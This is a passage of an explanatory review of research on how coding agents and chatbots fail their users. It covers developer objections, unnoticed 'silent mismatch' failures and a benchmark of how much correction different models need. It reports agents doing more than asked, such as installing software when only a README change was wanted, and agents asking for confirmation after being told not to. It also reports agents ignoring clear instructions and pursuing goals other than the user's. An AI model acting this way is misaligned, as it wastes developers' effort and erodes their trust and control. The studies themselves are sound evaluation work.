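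### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such corrections. They analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier version of *SWE-chat* and the rest from conversations that developers had saved in public projects using another tool. GPT-5.4 searched for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The same model then checked these episodes and discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent to be real.

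In 27 percent of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted. For example, a developer who wanted numbered pages might ask for pagination and get a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The researchers traced 44 percent of these misreadings to an underspecified instruction.

They also assigned causes to all the episodes, sometimes more than one:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
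| The agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The record doesn't show the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was underspecified | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before finding out enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of something said earlier | 4.3% |
| The agent's usual practice overrode an explicit instruction | 2.4% |

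Misreadings caused by an underspecified instruction make up about 12 percent of all episodes (44 percent of 27 percent). About 30 percent of episodes involved a misreading, an underspecified instruction or both. More often, the developer had said what they wanted and the agent did something else. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. *SWE-chat* includes a user who asked for a change to a README file, a project's introductory document. The agent started installing software, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

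The 15.4 percent attributed to underspecified instructions is uncertain. The share would be about 42 percent if underspecified instructions also caused every episode whose cause is unknown. Even people found causes hard to judge, as the two reviewers gave identical answers for 65 of 100 episodes. GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answers in 72.

The study's definition of an episode may also miss more of the failures that began with a gap in the instruction than of those that followed a clear one. A developer who asked for numbered pages can object that the agent ignored the instruction, but one who forgot to ask may just write "use numbered pages, please", which could look like an ordinary next request and not count as an episode.

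Tang and colleagues report that 90.5 percent of the episodes wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust but did no damage to the software. They stress that 91 percent of the visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back, but only 9 percent of episodes had a visible resolution. They also counted an episode only if the developer had objected, which largely excluded mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed first. The study is therefore much better evidence of what developers complain about than of how often agents correct themselves.

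*SWE-chat* reports that users pushed back after roughly 46 percent of prompts. This includes changes of mind such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so it is not the rate at which agents failed. A small model labelled the messages, and it agreed with people on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

### Failures that leave no complaint

Users can't object to a mistake they haven't noticed, and some who notice one leave without mentioning it. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, using notes that it and two other models had made. It found failures in 63 percent of the conversations, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common pattern, called a "silent mismatch", the AI pursued a different goal from the user's, but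 its answer was plausible enough that nobody remarked on it.

However, 63 percent of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to complain. Among the longer conversations, the share of failures without a complaint fell to 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests and found far fewer failures, nearly all of them still invisible. But this test used only single messages, so it is weak evidence of whether today's users notice mistakes.

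The assessment also relied on a model to infer what the user wanted. This may be easy when someone asks for the capital of Peru, but it is harder when a manager asks an agent to "clean up the customer list", because the manager's reasons may never appear in the conversation. If the agent tidies the newsletter list and the manager says "thanks", the record looks like a success even if the manager meant the billing list.

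The questions an agent should have asked are missing from these records for the same reason. Anthropic can count how often Claude Code asks questions, but measuring the share of gaps in users' instructions that it asks about would require knowing what each user left unsaid. Researchers could interview users soon after a sample of sessions, though users might by then have adjusted their memory of the goal to fit the result. For privacy reasons, the researchers in Anthropic's February study couldn't read the underlying sessions and had to rely on Claude's classifications.

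Some bad sessions never reach the public collections. Developers in *SWE-chat* share a session when they save code from it, so sessions whose output they abandoned entirely may be missing. A model gave the available sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20 percent of all sessions and scored zero, the average would fall to about 59.

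### Giving different agents the same work

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether one agent needs more correction than another, because people may use the agents for different jobs. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned real coding sessions into 109 repeatable tasks, nearly half of them from *SWE-chat*. Each task began with the original user's first request. A simulated user then followed the agent's progress and gave feedback based on what the original user had wanted.

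The researchers, at Meta, ran seven models twice on every task, all in the same harness. They counted each explicit correction as 1 and each hint that something might be wrong as 0.2:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Average correction score per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
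| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

More successful models generally needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92. This figure depends heavily on the models at the top and bottom. Without MiniMax-2.7, it is about −0.81, and the four models from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.1 show no such pattern. Some correlation would be expected anyway, because the simulated user makes corrections when the work goes wrong, and such work is less likely to succeed.

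The weakest model had a correction score 57 percent higher than the strongest model's and still failed more often. A manager who chose an agent by looking only at finished work would miss the extra correction. But even the best model needed more than one correction per task on average, so a manager who switched to it would still have to follow the work.

Four people who tried to tell the simulated user's conversations from real ones mistook the simulated one for real in 46 percent of their judgments, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the simulated user conveyed only 71 to 74 percent of what the original users had asked for, on a weighted measure. It also couldn't interrupt an agent mid-turn, or look at a screen and see, as a developer might, that a button had turned out grey.

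Wu and colleagues started from 11,260 sessions and kept only those with clear goals and results they could check. They acknowledge that the remaining sessions include little ambiguous or open-ended work. The correction scores therefore come mostly from users who knew what they wanted. A manager who hadn't yet decided what to do about inactive customers would probably have been excluded.
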